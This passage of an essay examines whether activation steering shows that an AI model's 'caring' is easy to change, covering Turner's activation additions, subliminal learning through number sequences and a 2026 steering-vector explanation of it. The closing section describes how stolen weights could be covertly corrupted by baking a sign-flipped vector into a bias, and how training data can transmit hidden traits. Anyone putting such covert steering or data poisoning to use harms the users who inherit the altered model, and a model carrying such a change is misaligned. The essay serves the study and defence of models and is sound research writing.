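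The drug comparison seems the most useful for thinking about caring, because a drug can change what a person pursues for an evening without determining what they care about over a lifetime. None of the comparisons can replace tests of what a steered model does.

### The argument that caring is easy to change

The case for thinking that an AI's caring is easy to change can be set out in four steps:

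1. A small push to a model's activations changes its dispositions.
2. The model's abilities mostly survive.
3. Its caring is therefore separable from its knowledge.
4. Its caring is therefore easy to change.

Steering takes only a few thousand numbers and no retraining, but the added vector is often large compared with the model's activations, as it was with the emotion vectors that changed Claude's choices. Many of the resulting changes were also narrow, like those from the card-game vectors.

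The claim about abilities holds at moderate steering strengths and on broad tests, but researchers have seldom checked whether a steered model still understands what people value. A model that has become indifferent to someone's distress should still be able to recognise the distress and predict what would relieve it.

Even with that evidence, changing a model's choices without changing its knowledge would show a separation in only one direction. Neuropsychologists look for cases in both directions, such as one patient who has lost speech but not comprehension and another with the reverse. The equivalent here would be a second vector that changes what a model believes without changing its priorities. Turner and colleagues pushed GPT-2-XL towards a false belief with a vector made from the statements that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and that it is in France. Some of the steered completions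 then placed the tower in Rome, but the researchers did not test whether the model's preferences stayed the same.

That example also complicates the claim that caring is especially easy to change. If one vector can make a model less generous and another can change where it says the Eiffel Tower is, then perhaps strong enough steering can change almost anything in these models. To find out whether caring is easier to change, researchers would have to steer several facts and several priorities in the same model and compare how strong the steering must be to change the answers about each.

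### Why Turner gave up the name "value editing"

Turner originally called the technique "algebraic value editing". When a reader objected that the name was pretentious, since "we don't even know what values are", Turner replied that this was exactly why it had been phased out. The replacement, "activation additions", describes the procedure rather than its effect. Turner was also unsure how much the method could do, saying it might make "superficial stylistic edits" at worst and turn a model's priorities on and off at best.

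Many of the published results could be explained by steering changing the role a model is playing, or something like its mood, rather than its values. A hungry person wants a donut more than usual, but most people wouldn't say that the person's values have changed. The effects of steering are also temporary, like a mood, and end when the researcher stops.

But someone can make a mood permanent by writing the vector into the model's biases. If a person woke up one day indifferent to their friends, stayed that way for good, and made every choice accordingly, "mood" would be the wrong word for the change. A permanent change of mood or role could therefore amount to a change in caring if it affected choices consistently, including in unfamiliar situations. Permanence alone is not enough, because a bias that made a model mention weddings forever would not make it care about them.

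A trait that direct interference can override may still be stable in ordinary life. A man who has been careful with money for forty years may run up debts when current from a brain stimulator spreads to the wrong part of his subthalamic nucleus. His debts would not show that his earlier prudence was shallow. Similarly, a model's concern for its users might hold up well against arguments, flattery and pressure, even if someone with access to its activations could override it in an afternoon. Steering experiments measure only how easily that concern can be overridden by direct interference, so measuring how well it holds up in ordinary use requires testing the unsteered model under ordinary pressure.

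### How training can install a steering vector

The wrong training data can have a similar effect without anyone editing the activations. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered, a "teacher" model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers. Another copy of the same model, the "student", trains on these numbers and comes to prefer owls too, although the data never mention them.

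Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this with two vectors. The teacher's vector is the average shift in its activations when it is told to love an animal. The student's vector is the average shift that training produces. During training on 10,000 number sequences, a Qwen student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. A student trained on ordinary number sequences showed almost no such alignment.

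They then tested whether these vectors cause the effect. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model made it favour the animal. Cancelling the change along that vector in the trained student removed more than half of the preference. When they removed the teacher's vector while it wrote its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. When they steered the teacher with the vector instead of giving it an instruction, the student still picked up the preference.

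The effect also depends on what steering can do. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals in Qwen, and for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor the training had any effect. A student could learn even a random vector, but this did not give it a recognisable trait. The vector seems to leave two traces in the teacher's output. One is visible in the meaning of the text, and the researchers filtered it out. The other is a faint statistical pattern, specific to that model, from which the student can recover the vector, and the vector then brings back the meaning. This would also explain why the preference rarely passes between different models.

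So far, the effect is limited. The preference passed on only when the student trained with LoRA and certain methods for adjusting the weights, not when all the weights could change. The student's vector did not account for all of the preference, and Gemma learned much less than Qwen. The process also takes a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats it as recovering a signal from very noisy measurements, in which errors too small to see at any one step can dominate the final result. Editing a bias is far easier for someone who has the weights, but training data matter because someone without the weights could use them to influence the model.

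Developers already use persona vectors to predict and limit changes in a model's character, relying on the link between training and steering. That link suggests that at least some of what training does to a model's preferences is the same sort of change a researcher makes by adding a steering vector.

### Correction and corruption

If a model's caring is easy to change, a developer who finds that the model is indifferent to the people it affects may be able to correct this without retraining it. They could test the correction for a day, adjust its strength, and withdraw it if it did harm. For similar reasons, clinicians prefer deep brain stimulation to destroying brain tissue.

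The same ease would help anyone who wanted to make the model worse. Changing the sign of α in h + αv turns a push towards concern into a push away from it, although the effects are not always equal and opposite, as the altruism vector showed. Someone who stole the weights could write the new vector into a bias and pass the model on, and the next user would see no steering. Further training might restore the original behaviour, but it might equally undo a developer's correction. Making models resist steering would not solve the problem either, because it would also block corrections.

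Corrupting a model is probably easier than correcting it. To correct a model, a developer needs a vector that improves its choices in untested situations without harming its other abilities. An attacker may need only one harmful behaviour and can accept a great deal of damage to the model's other abilities. Patients are protected from unwanted changes partly because hardly anyone can reach their electrodes or the settings. A model kept on a company's servers has some similar protection as long as the company keeps its weights secure. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can steer the model towards better or worse behaviour.
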